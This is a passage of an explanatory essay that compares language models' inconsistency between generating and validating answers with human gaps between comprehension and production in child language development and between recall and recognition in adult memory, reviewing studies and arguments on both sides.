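# Human gaps between judging and producing as a baseline for inconsistent language models

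## The gap between judging and producing, in people and in language models

People can often tell that a sentence is ungrammatical, that an answer is right or that a singer is flat even when they could not do better themselves. Psychologists and linguists have studied this gap between judging and producing for more than sixty years, above all in children who are learning to talk. More recently, computer scientists have found something that looks similar in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a model is shown an answer it wrote and asked whether it is correct, it sometimes outputs "no". Some researchers compare models with people to defend models against the charge that they understand nothing, and others do so to support that charge. Both arguments depend on facts about people as well as models, and both assume a similarity between the two that may not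 exist.

In 1960 the psychologists Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a boy who called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis". When adults asked whether it was his "fis", he rejected the word. When they asked whether it was his fish, he said, "Yes, my fis." He could hear the difference between two sounds but could not yet produce it. *Learning to Pronounce First Words in Three Languages*, a study built around a computer simulation of an infant, recounts that a child in this position may also insist that he never said the wrong form. He apparently notices the error in an adult's speech but not in his own.

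Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that in September 2023 ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but responded "False" to the prompt "7+8=15, True or False".

### How a model answers, and how it gives a verdict

A language model is a large mathematical function whose settings come from training on a lot of text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate an answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until the answer ends.

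Some earlier designs had separate pathways for input and output text. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) point out in *Production and Perception in LLMs* that most current models process both through the same next-token prediction. In their experiment, changing the prompt was enough to turn the same words from something to write into something to rate. A model wrote a poem in response to a plain request. The researchers then fed the poem back in, token by token, after a prompt asking for a rating, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each token this time.

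Experimenters usually get a verdict from a language model by prompting it with a question and a candidate answer and asking for one word, "True" or "False". If they have access to the model's probabilities, they can also compare how likely it is to answer "Yes" or "No". *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment by Hu and Frank that used two methods. One asked models which was the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other asked for no verdict and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. Comparing the sentence probabilities often gave better results.

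A person can judge a sentence by nodding, without saying anything, but a language model judges by continuing a prompt, so its verdict is itself generated text, usually one word long. A bad verdict may therefore come from the prompt as much as from anything the model lacks.

### Generator–validator consistency

Li and colleagues measured the kind of inconsistency shown in the anecdote about 7 + 8. They call a prompt that asks for an answer a generator query, and a prompt that asks the same model about that answer a validator query. Generator–validator consistency is the percentage of cases in which the model's response to the validator query agrees with the answer it generated. In this simple form, the measure is flawed because a model that responded "True" to everything would score 100%.

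The researchers randomised the tests, so guessing would score about 50%. In arithmetic, the model had to write one correct and one incorrect answer to a question such as 89541 − 9374. A case counted as consistent when the model's later judgment of an answer matched whether it had written that answer as correct or incorrect. For general-knowledge questions and for rewriting sentences in a given style, the researchers offered two options in random order and checked whether the model picked the one it had put forward.

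GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, was consistent 76% of the time. That is an average over five tasks, and the tasks were far apart:

| Task | GPT-4's consistency |
|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 95.3% |
| Rewriting a sentence in a given style | 94.3% |
| Addition and subtraction | 75.6% |
| Changing one number in a sum so that it reaches a target | 62.0% |
| Writing in line with an assigned persona when the task conflicts with its beliefs | 52.0% |

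The older GPT-3.5 averaged slightly higher, at 79.1%, and the open model Alpaca-30B averaged 59.9%. The 76% average combines near-perfect agreement on familiar tasks with agreement close to chance on the last one.

The consistency percentage has two limits that matter for any comparison with people. A model that writes a wrong answer and then endorses it counts as consistent, so a consistent model can still be wrong. And an inconsistent pair does not show which half went wrong. Li and colleagues note that if a model rewrites a sentence to be funnier and then picks the original as funnier, either the rewrite or the verdict failed. They also scored the two halves separately for Alpaca-30B. When the task was to change one number to reach a target, 97% of its verdicts were right but only 44% of its own attempts succeeded. On style rewriting, 75% of its verdicts were right and 89% of its rewrites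 succeeded. The two kinds of score are not strictly comparable, because a verdict can be right by luck half the time, but the model seems to have been better at judging on the first task and better at producing on the second.

Training can shrink the gap. Li and colleagues retrained Alpaca-30B only on pairs where its answer and verdict had agreed, without labels for which answers were correct. Its consistency rose from about 60% to over 90%, and its answers and verdicts also improved on average.

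The models in that study are now three years old, but the problem persists in newer ones. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, write that even frontier models may generate a response with high probability and then judge it incorrect, or the other way round. They add a complication that the 7 + 8 example doesn't show. Someone who asks for an example of a noble gas will often hear helium and hardly ever oganesson, although both are correct. A good validator should accept both, but a good generator need not produce them equally often, because helium is a far more common name. A low probability of producing an answer is therefore not a sign of rejecting it, and we should expect some mismatch between the two roles even in a system that never contradicts itself.

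### The terms

Producing means making something, such as a sentence, a sung note, an answer or a design. For a model, it means generating text. Judging means deciding whether a given example is correct, good or of a certain kind. Comprehension means working out the meaning of what one hears or reads, and is narrower in that it concerns only language. The boy with the fish comprehended both questions and also judged one of the words to be wrong. Researchers who study models use other labels, such as "validating", "listening" and "perception", and do not always separate judging from comprehension.

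An asymmetry is a difference in performance, in either direction, between producing and judging or comprehending versions of a task. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) illustrates the more familiar direction, in which producing is harder, with the question "How old is the current king of France?" Most people see at once that "There is no king of France" is a fitting reply. To produce that reply, a speaker has to notice the false assumption, decide to challenge it instead of answering, and find the words. These extra steps are task demands, which are difficulties that come from the way someone tests an ability and not from the ability itself.

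Most of this debate still uses the distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, the speaker-hearer's knowledge of the language, and performance, the actual use of language in real situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker free of memory limits, distraction and slips. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, but people don't take these as proof that the speaker does not know English.

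Chomsky describes linguistic competence as neutral between speaker and hearer, so the same knowledge serves both speaking and understanding. On this account, when a person accepts the right form but says the wrong one, a single competence underlies both the judgment and the speech, unless there is reason to think the gap reflects separate abilities. Chomsky also warns that people's reports about what they know may be mistaken, so their judgments are only indirect evidence of competence.

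Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence in a way that avoids the objection that machines have no knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can succeed without competence by cheating, or fail despite being competent by panicking. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) proposes that if models have competence at all, it lies in the probabilities they assign to strings of words, while what they write when prompted is performance. By that standard, ChatGPT's "15" and its "False" are both performance, and neither is automatically better evidence of what the model has learned.

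### Two arguments that use people as the baseline

A human baseline is people's performance on the same tasks, used to interpret a model's results. It can mislead when people and models are tested under different conditions. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

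Even under fair conditions, the comparison can go wrong in two opposite ways, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts. One is anthropomorphism, which means reading human-like traits into a model's output too easily. The other is what the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, which means dismissing a capacity because it does not appear in a recognisably human way, or because it falls short of standards that people would not meet either.

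One argument from the human baseline guards against anthropodenial. Millière and Rathkopf supply its motive. Psychologists, they observe, accept that people can fail a test despite having the competence, while researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost only to discount success. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise raises the question whether it is always right to disregard performance errors in people but not in models. Applied to judging and producing, the reasoning may be called the allowance argument, because it claims for models an allowance that people already get:

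1. People often judge well what they cannot produce.
2. When a person does so, we do not conclude that the person lacks understanding.
3. The inconsistencies between what language models generate and what they judge are of the same kind.
4. Therefore we should not conclude from these inconsistencies that language models lack understanding.

The other argument guards against anthropomorphism, and may be called the prerequisite argument. Its human half comes from *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), with its claim that in people basic understanding almost always comes before expert-level output, and Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, press a related point about tests that would prove understanding in a person. It runs:

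1. In people, expert production presupposes understanding of the thing produced.
2. Language models produce expert-level work of kinds that they cannot reliably judge.
3. Therefore a language model's expert-level production is not evidence that it understands.

These claims need to be checked in different ways. Experiments can test whether people often judge well what they cannot produce. They can also test whether expert production requires understanding, but that claim becomes true by definition if we only call people experts when they understand the work. The claim that we do not deny understanding to a person who judges well and produces badly describes how observers treat that person. It matters only if the observers are right, and they may be right partly because such a person usually shows other signs of understanding, which a model may or may not show.

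That language models produce what they cannot reliably judge is an empirical claim about models, and it can go out of date with each new model. The claim that their inconsistencies are "of the same kind" as human gaps is a comparison, so it needs facts about both people and models, and a standard of sameness. If sameness means having the same cause, matching scores cannot settle the question, because two systems could show the same pattern of scores for unrelated reasons.

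The two conclusions are inferences, and each depends on a premise missing from its list. The allowance argument assumes that similar cases should be treated alike. The prerequisite argument assumes that a model that fails a test of judging lacks understanding, but an opponent can reply that the test's wording caused the failure.

The arguments also rely on gaps that run in opposite directions. In the allowance argument, people judge better than they produce, and the argument works only if the model's inconsistency resembles that gap. In the prerequisite argument, the model produces better than it judges, which is a problem because people supposedly do not. Someone could still accept both conclusions, that inconsistency does not prove a lack of understanding and that fluent output does not prove understanding. But a model cannot have both gaps on the same task, measured the same way.

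The gaps in the two opening cases run in opposite directions. The boy heard the right word but said the wrong one, while ChatGPT wrote the right sum and then called it false. Anyone who wants to excuse ChatGPT by comparing it to the boy needs either a human case in which someone produces the right thing and then rejects it, or a reason to think that the direction of the gap does not matter.

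## Understanding and speaking in young children

Young children's understanding can be ahead of their speech or behind it. A toddler will often fetch a ball when his mother asks for it, long before he says "ball" himself. Less often, children say something correctly but misinterpret the same kind of sentence when they hear it from someone else. These cases are the closer parallel to ChatGPT's rejected sum.

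### Understanding ahead of speaking

In the classic 1963 experiment, Fraser, Bellugi and Brown tested three-year-olds on ten grammatical contrasts, such as the one between direct and indirect objects. Whitehurst and Vasta (1975) describe the design in *Is Language Acquired Through Imitation?* For each contrast, the researchers prepared two sentences that differed only in that contrast, such as "The girl shows the dog the cat" and "The girl shows the cat the dog", and a picture for each. In the imitation task, the child repeated each sentence after the experimenter. In the comprehension task, the experimenter read out both sentences and showed both pictures without indicating which matched which, then repeated the sentences one at a time while the child pointed to the matching picture. The production task began the same way, but the experimenter then pointed to each picture and the child had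 to describe it.

On all ten contrasts the children did best at imitation, less well at comprehension and worst at production. Lovell and Dixon (1967) found the same order in children aged two to six, and in six- and seven-year-olds with intellectual disabilities. The original study is known for the gap between comprehension and production, but the children were better at repeating sentences, which is also a form of production, than at understanding them. A child can repeat "The girl shows the dog the cat" word for word without working out which animal is being shown to the other.

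The evidence that comprehension leads production is weaker than it seemed. Fernald (1972) reanalysed the experiment in *Control of grammar in imitation, comprehension, and production* and found that the scoring method had inflated errors on the production task. When he repeated the study, comprehension came out ahead with the faulty scoring, but there was no significant difference without it. In the same year Baird published *On the role of chance in imitation-comprehension-production test results*. The child has only two pictures to choose from, so luck can raise comprehension scores, as it can for a model's verdicts.

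Some individual cases show a gap between understanding and speaking that is too large for scoring to explain. In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg reported on a boy who was physically unable to speak but understood complex grammar as a mature speaker does. Whitehurst and Vasta also mention a child with no physical impairment whose speech was severely delayed, but who scored in the normal range on a language test that required only comprehension. These cases show that someone can learn to understand a language without speaking it, but not that ordinary toddlers have a similar gap, since a specific impairment prevented Lenneberg's boy from speaking.

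Most of the evidence on ordinary toddlers comes from their parents, who tell researchers which words on a list of common words the child understands and which the child says. In *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence*, D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) used a British questionnaire of this kind, with 418 words in 19 categories, including body parts, household items and actions. They had data on 1,210 typically developing children between 12 and 25 months old. They describe the usual finding, that children understand more words than they say, as universal across languages and ages.

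They wanted to know whether Williams syndrome is an exception. People with this genetic condition are typically unusually sociable and have particularly weak visuospatial abilities. Parents of children with Williams syndrome had told earlier researchers that their children could say many words they did not understand, while parents of children with Down syndrome had described the ordinary pattern.

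The researchers collected questionnaires for 67 children with Williams syndrome, aged from seven months to six years. These children learn words late, so comparing them with typical children of the same age would have been misleading. The researchers therefore used the typical children to draw a curve that predicts how many words a child says from how many the child understands. A child above the curve says more words than is typical for that level of understanding. If children with Williams syndrome followed the typical pattern, about half of them should have been above the curve, but 47 of the 67 were. Only 9 of 27 children with Down syndrome and 4 of 15 with fragile X syndrome, another genetic condition, were above it.

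The gap was therefore smaller in Williams syndrome, but this study could not have found a reversed gap, because D'Souza and colleagues counted a word as produced only if the child also understood it. For example, a child might understand 100 words, say 60 of them, and also say 50 words he does not understand. He says 110 words in all, more than he understands, but the 50 words would not be counted. He would score 100 for comprehension and 60 for production, which is an ordinary gap.

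This rule is reasonable if the aim is to count the words a child really knows, because a child who parrots "thermometer" hasn't learned the word. But it means that the production score can never be higher than the comprehension score, even for a child who says more words than they understand. Such questionnaires can show how far understanding is ahead of speech, and whether that gap differs between groups, but they can't support the general claim that children never say more than they understand. The parents of children with Williams syndrome may well have been right, and the scoring could have shown a reversal only as a smaller gap.

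### Why a child may understand a word without saying it

One explanation is difficulty with articulation, which affected the boy with the "fis" and, in an extreme form, Lenneberg's boy. It probably accounts for part of the gap in the first years, but it can't account for all of it. D'Souza and colleagues point out that adults, who articulate well, also understand more words than they use.

Another explanation is that speaking requires children to retrieve words from memory. A child who hears "dog" only needs to find its meaning, but a child who sees a dog and wants to mention it has to recall the word without help.

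When speaking, the child also has to choose one word among many. Someone pointing at a golden retriever could call it a dog, a puppy, a pet, an animal or a golden retriever, and these words compete. Comprehension involves less competition, especially in experiments, where the child usually picks from a few pictures. This explanation overlaps with the one about retrieval, because competition would make the word harder to find. It also overlaps with the objection that production tests are simply more demanding, since an experimenter could reduce the competition by offering a choice of two words.

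D'Souza and colleagues built a neural network in which articulation could play no part. It had two grids of 144 artificial neurons each, one for the sounds of words and one for the appearance of objects. Each grid was a self-organising map, which learns without correction. When an input arrives, the neuron most similar to it becomes slightly more similar, and so do its neighbours. After many inputs, similar things, such as different dogs, end up close together on the grid. Links between the grids grew stronger whenever a sound and an object occurred together.

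The researchers trained the network on 20 invented words, each with eight slightly different sounds and eight versions of an object. The objects varied much more than the sounds, because real dogs differ in size, colour and posture while the word "dog" always sounds much the same. They tested comprehension by giving the network a sound and checking whether it activated the right place on the visual grid, and production by giving it an object and checking whether it activated the right sound.

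The network's comprehension was ahead of its production. This is not independent evidence that varied objects cause the gap in children, because the researchers had chosen the amounts of variation that consistently put comprehension ahead. Their next experiment is more informative. They altered the network in 17 ways and looked for the pattern they had seen in Williams syndrome, slow learning with a smaller gap. Shrinking the grids or adding random noise to the inputs slowed learning but did not reduce the gap. The gap shrank when they interfered with the way neighbouring neurons on the visual grid learn together. The network then stored each object as a separate item instead of grouping the dogs, and its production improved more than its comprehension.

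Only one of the 17 versions matched both parts of the pattern. It had smaller grids, noisier inputs and disrupted learning between neighbours on the visual grid, and its gap was about half the size of the original network's. In this model, the size of the gap depends on how the learner groups what it sees, and noisy vision alone does not change it. The result fits the visual difficulties of people with Williams syndrome. But one success in 17 attempts to match a known pattern shows only that the mechanism could work, not that it operates in children.

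The model could also explain why someone might say words easily but understand them poorly. A child who links a word to particular objects without forming the general category can name the objects she knows but may not grasp what the word covers. D'Souza and colleagues propose this as a possible reason people with Williams syndrome often speak fluently but struggle with concepts.

### Speaking ahead of understanding

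Understanding usually comes before speaking, so it can look like the fairer test of what someone knows, but in some areas of grammar a comprehension test would give a lower estimate of what a child can do than a production test. In *Comprehension and Production in Early Language Development*, Bates (1993) comments on a study of language in chimpanzees and finds it perfectly reasonable to ask, as the study did, whether comprehension is a better place to start than production.

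The best-studied case is word order. In "The car is pushing the cow", an adult knows from the word order that the car does the pushing. In 1975 Chapman and Miller tested 15 English-speaking children between 20 and 32 months old. When the children had to act out a sentence they heard with toys, they often made the wrong toy do the action. When they described an event that the experimenter acted out, they put the words in the right order more than 80% of the time.

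*Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions* (Cannizzaro and Hendriks, 2020) reports a similar study in Dutch. The participants were 15 two-year-olds (aged about two and a half to three) and 17 three-year-olds (aged about three and a half to four). All the sentences described animals and vehicles pushing or pulling.

In the comprehension test, the child heard a sentence such as "De auto duwt de koe" ("The car is pushing the cow") and saw two animated pictures, one of the car pushing the cow and one of the cow pushing the car. The child pointed to the matching picture. In the production test, the child saw one picture and told a hand puppet, who had closed his eyes, what was happening.

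The two-year-olds chose the right picture 54% of the time, little better than guessing, and the three-year-olds did so 70% of the time. In their own sentences, the two-year-olds put the subject before the object 81% of the time and the three-year-olds 92%. Adults scored 97% on the pictures and 100% on their own sentences.

The figure of 81% comes from only five of the 15 two-year-olds. The researchers excluded any child who did not give at least two usable answers for each type of sentence, which removed ten two-year-olds from the production test. The five who remained were probably among the better talkers, while the comprehension score comes from 13 children. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also compared only the items that the same child had answered usably in both tests. A gap remained. The younger children scored 62% in comprehension and 81% in production, and the older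 children scored 71% and 93%. Cannizzaro and Hendriks rely mainly on the three-year-olds.

Turkish verbs can carry evidential endings, which show how the speaker knows about an event, for instance whether she saw it or only heard about it. Ünal and Papafragou (2016) found in *Production–comprehension asymmetries and the acquisition of evidential morphology* that children aged three to six used these endings accurately but had difficulty understanding them on several kinds of test.

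Their explanation is that a speaker and a listener need different knowledge. A child choosing the right ending only needs to know how she found something out herself, but to interpret the ending she has to work out how someone else did. In a further experiment without language, the children had trouble reasoning about other people's evidence, but not about their own. This result is valuable because it shows separately that children struggle with a skill the comprehension task requires in addition to knowledge of the endings.

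Pronouns follow the same pattern. Zhang and Hudson (2018) report in *The Development of Temporal Concepts* that children say "him" and "her" from the age of two or three but usually do not understand them as adults do until six. Hendriks, whose book *Asymmetries between Language Production and Comprehension* covers many such cases, describes five-year-olds learning English and Dutch who use pronouns correctly but often misinterpret other people's. One explanation, which Zhang and Hudson summarise, is again about perspective. A listener has to consider which words the speaker could have chosen instead, and young children may not yet be able to do that. Zhang and Hudson also describe an explanation based on memory, in which a listener may have to keep several possible interpretations in mind at once.

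In these examples, the child has a particular person in mind when she says "him", but she has trouble when she has to work out whom someone else means. So when she uses the word correctly, she is not producing it without understanding.

Children can use words for time grammatically before they understand them. Zhang and Hudson describe a child of two and a half who put phrases such as "next Monday" and "last night" in the right places in his sentences but applied them to the wrong times. His production was ahead of his comprehension when scored for grammar, but not when scored for whether he got the time right. The order in which children learn time words also depends on the test. They tend to say "tomorrow" before "yesterday", but when researchers ask them to show a toy from yesterday or one for tomorrow, they understand "yesterday" first.

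### How one grammar can produce correct speech and wrong interpretations

Hendriks, de Hoop and Lamers argue in *Asymmetries in Language Use Reveal Asymmetries in the Grammar* that a child could have a single body of grammatical knowledge, as Chomsky proposed, and still be unable to interpret a sentence pattern that she uses correctly. They use Optimality Theory, which Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky introduced in 1993.

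In this theory, a grammar is a set of constraints ranked by importance. The constraints can conflict, and a sentence may violate some of them and still be correct. The speaker or listener first compares possible outputs on the highest-ranked constraint. The output that violates it least wins, however badly it does on the rest. If several outputs tie, the speaker or listener compares them on the next constraint. Languages rank the constraints differently, and a child has to learn the ranking of her language.

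The example involves two constraints. Precedence requires the subject to come before the object, and Prominence requires the subject to be more animate than the object. A living subject acting on a lifeless object satisfies Prominence. There is one violation if both are living or both are lifeless, and two if a lifeless subject acts on a living object.

In English, Precedence ranks above Prominence. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that young children start with the opposite ranking. Human languages can have this ranking. In Awtuw, a language of Papua New Guinea, listeners take the most animate noun as the subject unless it has an ending that marks it as the object.

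Suppose a child with this ranking hears "The car is hitting the boy". She has two possible interpretations, and the table shows how many times each violates the constraints.

| What the child takes the sentence to mean | Prominence | Precedence |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits the boy | 2 | 0 |
| The boy hits the car | 0 | 1 |

The child considers Prominence first. The interpretation in which the boy hits the car does not violate it, so she chooses it and misunderstands the sentence. An adult considers Precedence first and understands the sentence correctly.

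Now suppose the same child sees a car hit a boy and wants to describe it. This time the meaning is fixed and she has to choose between two word orders.

| What the child says to mean that the car hits the boy | Prominence | Precedence |
|---|---|---|
| "Car hit boy" | 2 | 0 |
| "Boy hit car" | 2 | 1 |

Both sentences violate Prominence twice, because in the event the child has in mind the subject is a car and the object is a boy, whatever the word order. The choice therefore depends on Precedence, which "Car hit boy" satisfies. An adult would choose the same sentence, so the child's wrong ranking has no effect when she speaks.

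So the same constraints in the same order give correct speech and a wrong interpretation. This gap does not require separate knowledge for speaking and listening, but it undermines the idea that correct speech proves the child has the adult grammar. In this account, comprehension is the more revealing test because the mistake in the ranking affects only comprehension.

The account fits the data only roughly. The table below compares its predictions with the percentage of correct interpretations in Chapman and Miller's study and in the Dutch study. The example sentences are in English and resemble those Chapman and Miller used. The Dutch sentences followed the same patterns, with animals and vehicles.

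| Type of sentence | Prediction if Prominence ranks first | English, under three | Dutch two-year-olds | Dutch three-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The girl is hitting the car" | Right | 93.8% | 72% | 79% |
| "The boy is hitting the girl" | Right | 66.5% | 40% | 73% |
| "The car is hitting the boat" | Right | 65.2% | 54% | 71% |
| "The car is hitting the boy" | Wrong | 50.1% | 48% | 54% |

Children did best when a living subject acted on a lifeless object, as the account predicts. But a child who strictly ranked Prominence first would misinterpret "The car is hitting the boy" every time, whereas the children got it right about half the time. Such a child would also always be right when the two nouns were equally animate, because Precedence would break the tie. The English-speaking children were right on only about two-thirds of these sentences, and the youngest Dutch children did worst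 of all on sentences with two animals.

Hendriks and colleagues acknowledge that sentences with equally animate nouns are harder to explain. They suggest that prominence may also depend on things other than animacy, such as what the child sees at the time or knows about the world, and that children may pay attention to only some of these at first. That could be true, but it makes the account harder to test. The scores look more like those of children who give some weight to both cues than of children who follow one strict order.

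The account also implies that animacy has no effect on speech, but Cannizzaro and Hendriks found that children were more likely to put the subject first when it was an animal. They suggest that words for living things are easier to retrieve from memory, which is plausible but not part of the account.

Evidence from adults supports the theory better. Dutch adults nearly always chose the correct picture, but they took about 2.3 seconds when the subject was a vehicle and about 2.0 seconds when it was an animal. On this theory, adults still have the animacy constraint but have learned to rank it below word order. However, adults would also respond more slowly if animacy were just a useful clue about who is likely to be doing what, so the timing does not show that the constraint belongs to the grammar.

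### Are the comprehension tests simply harder?

In 1995 Bates, Dale and Thal argued that the gap in word order comes from the tests. Acting out a sentence with toys is demanding because the child has to remember the sentence, choose the toys and move them. She may fall back on habits such as picking up the animal first. Speech tests may instead overestimate a child's grammar, because she can repeat sentence patterns she has memorised.

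Cannizzaro and Hendriks designed their study partly to meet this objection. Pointing at a picture should be easier than acting out a sentence, and they added an even easier test, in which the children only watched the two animated pictures while they heard a sentence and a camera tracked their eyes. If the children understood the sentence but had trouble with pointing, they should have looked at the right picture. They looked at it more as the sentence went on, but on average never more than about 60% of the time, compared with almost 80% for adults.

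This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the adults' eye movements were recorded while they had to choose a picture, whereas the children were only watching. Three-year-olds may find a watching task too easy and stop paying attention, as Cannizzaro and Hendriks recognise.

Their evidence also includes a result that points the other way. Cannizzaro had earlier asked other Dutch children to act out the same sentences about animals and vehicles with toys. The three-year-olds got 92% right, compared with 70% for those who pointed at pictures in the later study, even though acting out was supposed to be harder. The two-year-olds did badly on both tests, scoring 59% with toys and 54% with pictures. So at three, the size of the gap depends heavily on the test, and it isn't clear that we know which tests are easy for a child.

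Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff showed 17-month-olds two videos while a voice asked, for example, "Where is Cookie Monster washing Big Bird?" The children looked longer at the matching video, although word order was their only clue. Yet children a year older did no better than chance with two animals, which is hard to explain unless something in the test interferes.

The pattern in the children's mistakes is the best reply to the objection that the comprehension tests were merely confusing. Confusion alone should produce errors of all kinds, but the errors depended on which of the two nouns named an animal, both in the picture test and, for the three-year-olds, in their eye movements. However, a child who knows the rule about word order might fail to use it when a test is difficult, and fall back on the sensible guess that living things do the pushing. This would produce the same effect of animacy.

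Cannizzaro and Hendriks argue that the children could not have described the pictures simply by repeating sentences they had memorised. As the children spoke, their eyes also moved from the one doing the pushing to the one being pushed, just as adults' eyes did, which suggests that they were putting a sentence together in the adult way. However, they had just heard sentences with the same verb and structure in the test where they only watched. The researchers did this deliberately so that the children would know what kind of sentence to use, and it may have made speaking a little easier.

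In many languages, children use singular and plural verb forms correctly in everyday speech but do not seem to understand them before the age of five. In *Asymmetries in the acquisition of subject-verb agreement in Dutch*, Verhagen and Blom (2014) pointed out that the evidence for good speech and the evidence for poor understanding came from very different situations. They tested both abilities in Dutch two- and three-year-olds with the same materials. The children chose between pictures in the comprehension test and completed sentences in the speaking test.

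In comprehension, the children did better than chance on plural verbs but not on singular ones. In production, they were slightly more accurate on both. So a gap remained when the materials were the same, but it was much smaller than earlier studies had assumed. This partly supports both sides, since some of the original gap came from comparing unlike tests and some did not. Even with the same materials, though, completing a sentence and choosing a picture are different tasks.

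How well children seem to understand the word "some" can depend heavily on the test. If every rose in a garden is red, an adult will usually object to "Some of the roses are red", because it suggests that others are not. *Complex Inferential Processes Are Needed for Implicature Comprehension* (Mognon, Sprenger and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence on children. In one study, 11-year-olds objected to statements such as "Some giraffes have long necks" only 15% of the time, but even adults objected only 59% of the time. In another, where the sentences described pictures, six-year-olds did nearly as well as adults (83% against 87%). A group of five-year-olds who failed that test were right 95% of the time when they heard one sentence with "some" and one with "all" and had to say which described the picture better.

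Test conditions therefore account for a lot, but not for everything. Katsos and Smith tested the same children as listeners and as speakers. A character called Mr Caveman answered questions about a story, and the children usually accepted his answer when he said that some of the carrots had been picked up, although all of them had. When the children had to describe such a scene themselves, they said "all", gave the number, or simply said "the carrots", but did not use "some".

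Katsos and his colleagues attribute this to tolerance. They think children notice that Mr Caveman's sentence is a poor choice but don't consider it bad enough to call wrong, since it is literally true. Mognon and colleagues doubt that young children are so tolerant, because children as young as 18 months try to correct a misunderstanding even when it has got them the toy they wanted. They argue instead that the listener has to consider what else the speaker might have said, while the speaker only has to describe what she sees.

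Of these studies, this one comes closest to generating an answer and then judging it, because the children had to say whether a sentence was right. But they approved a poor description that they would not have given themselves, which is the reverse of ChatGPT's mistake with 7 + 8.

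## Recognising an answer one could not have produced

Adults also have trouble retrieving words. Someone who can't think of the capital of Australia may pick out Canberra as soon as she sees it in a list. In what psychologists call a recall test, people retrieve an item themselves, sometimes with a cue. In a recognition test, they see items and say which ones they studied or which are right. Recall is a kind of producing and recognition is a kind of judging, so memory research bears directly on the gap between the two, and it does so in adults who have no difficulty speaking or following instructions.

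### Generating candidates, then recognising one

One influential theory holds that a person recalls words from a list by generating candidates and reporting only those she recognises. Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, describes a version of this generation-recognition theory in which memory consists of nodes, roughly one for each concept. Studying a list attaches a tag to the nodes of the words on it. When a recognition test presents a word, the person automatically reaches its node and looks for a tag. In a recall test, she has to go through some of the nodes and report the tagged ones.

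On this theory, recall and recognition both depend on the same tag, but recognition is usually easier because it skips the search. If a person's search never reaches the node for "chair", she won't recall the word, although she would have recognised it.

The simplest form of the theory also predicts that people will recognise every word they recall, since each recalled word has already passed the check. *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory* (Muter, 1978) attributes this prediction to the accounts that Kintsch and Bahrick published in 1970.

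### How one strength can give two very different scores

A large gap between judging and producing can remain even when a person considers every possible answer to a question. Suppose each answer feels right to some degree, which we can call its strength. The strengths of wrong answers follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The strength of the right answer follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a mean of 2. The person always chooses the answer with the greatest strength.

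Suppose the right answer happens to have strength x. A single wrong answer is weaker than this with probability Φ(x), the proportion of the bell curve that lies below x. If there are m candidates, then m − 1 of them are wrong, and all of them are weaker with probability Φ(x) multiplied by itself m − 1 times. To get the overall chance of success, we average this over all the strengths that the right answer might have, weighting each by its probability density, φ(x − 2):

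P(m) = ∫ φ(x − 2) Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx

| Number of candidates | Chance of choosing the right one | Chance for someone who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 50% |
| 10 | 67% | 10% |
| 100 | 32% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 0.1% |

The person knows the same thing in every row, but her score falls from 92% when she chooses between two options to 12% when she answers an open question with 1,000 possible answers. An experimenter might conclude that she can judge but not produce, even though both scores come from the same knowledge. The same arithmetic could apply to a language model that ranks a fact above an alternative but never generates it.

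The result is similar when she judges single answers true or false. If she accepts every answer with a strength above 1, she will accept about 84% of correct answers and reject about 84% of wrong ones. But among 1,000 candidates, she would still accept about 160 wrong ones. If she generated candidates and stopped at the first that seemed correct, she would usually stop at a wrong one.

The choice of wrong options matters as much as their number. If the experimenter offered her only two options, but the wrong one was always whichever of the 999 wrong answers felt strongest to her, she would succeed just 12% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This is because the right answer would have to feel stronger than all 999. In practice, Sydney would be a harder alternative to Canberra than Oslo would.

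The calculation shows that a large gap can arise from a single store of knowledge, though not that people have only one. It leaves out that people rarely think of every candidate and that the strengths of similar answers probably rise and fall together. Its most doubtful assumption is that an answer has the same strength however someone asks for it.

### Words that people recall but do not recognise

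By 1968 Endel Tulving had evidence against the idea that people recognise whatever they can recall. In *When is recall higher than recognition?* (Tulving, 1968), 16 students learned 48 pairs of words and sometimes failed to recognise words that they could reproduce, even with unlimited time. Tulving and Thomson made the effect much larger in 1973. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe their experiment, which had four stages:

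1. People studied pairs such as "whisky – WATER". The experimenters told them to learn the word in capitals and said that the other word might help them later.
2. They saw a new word, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. Often one of these was "water".
3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that they remembered from the capitals in the first stage.
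4. They saw "whisky" again and tried to recall the word that had gone with it.

People recalled 63% of the words in the last stage. They circled only 24% of the studied words that they had written down in the second stage. Someone could write "water", fail to recognise it, and then recall it a few minutes later in response to "whisky".

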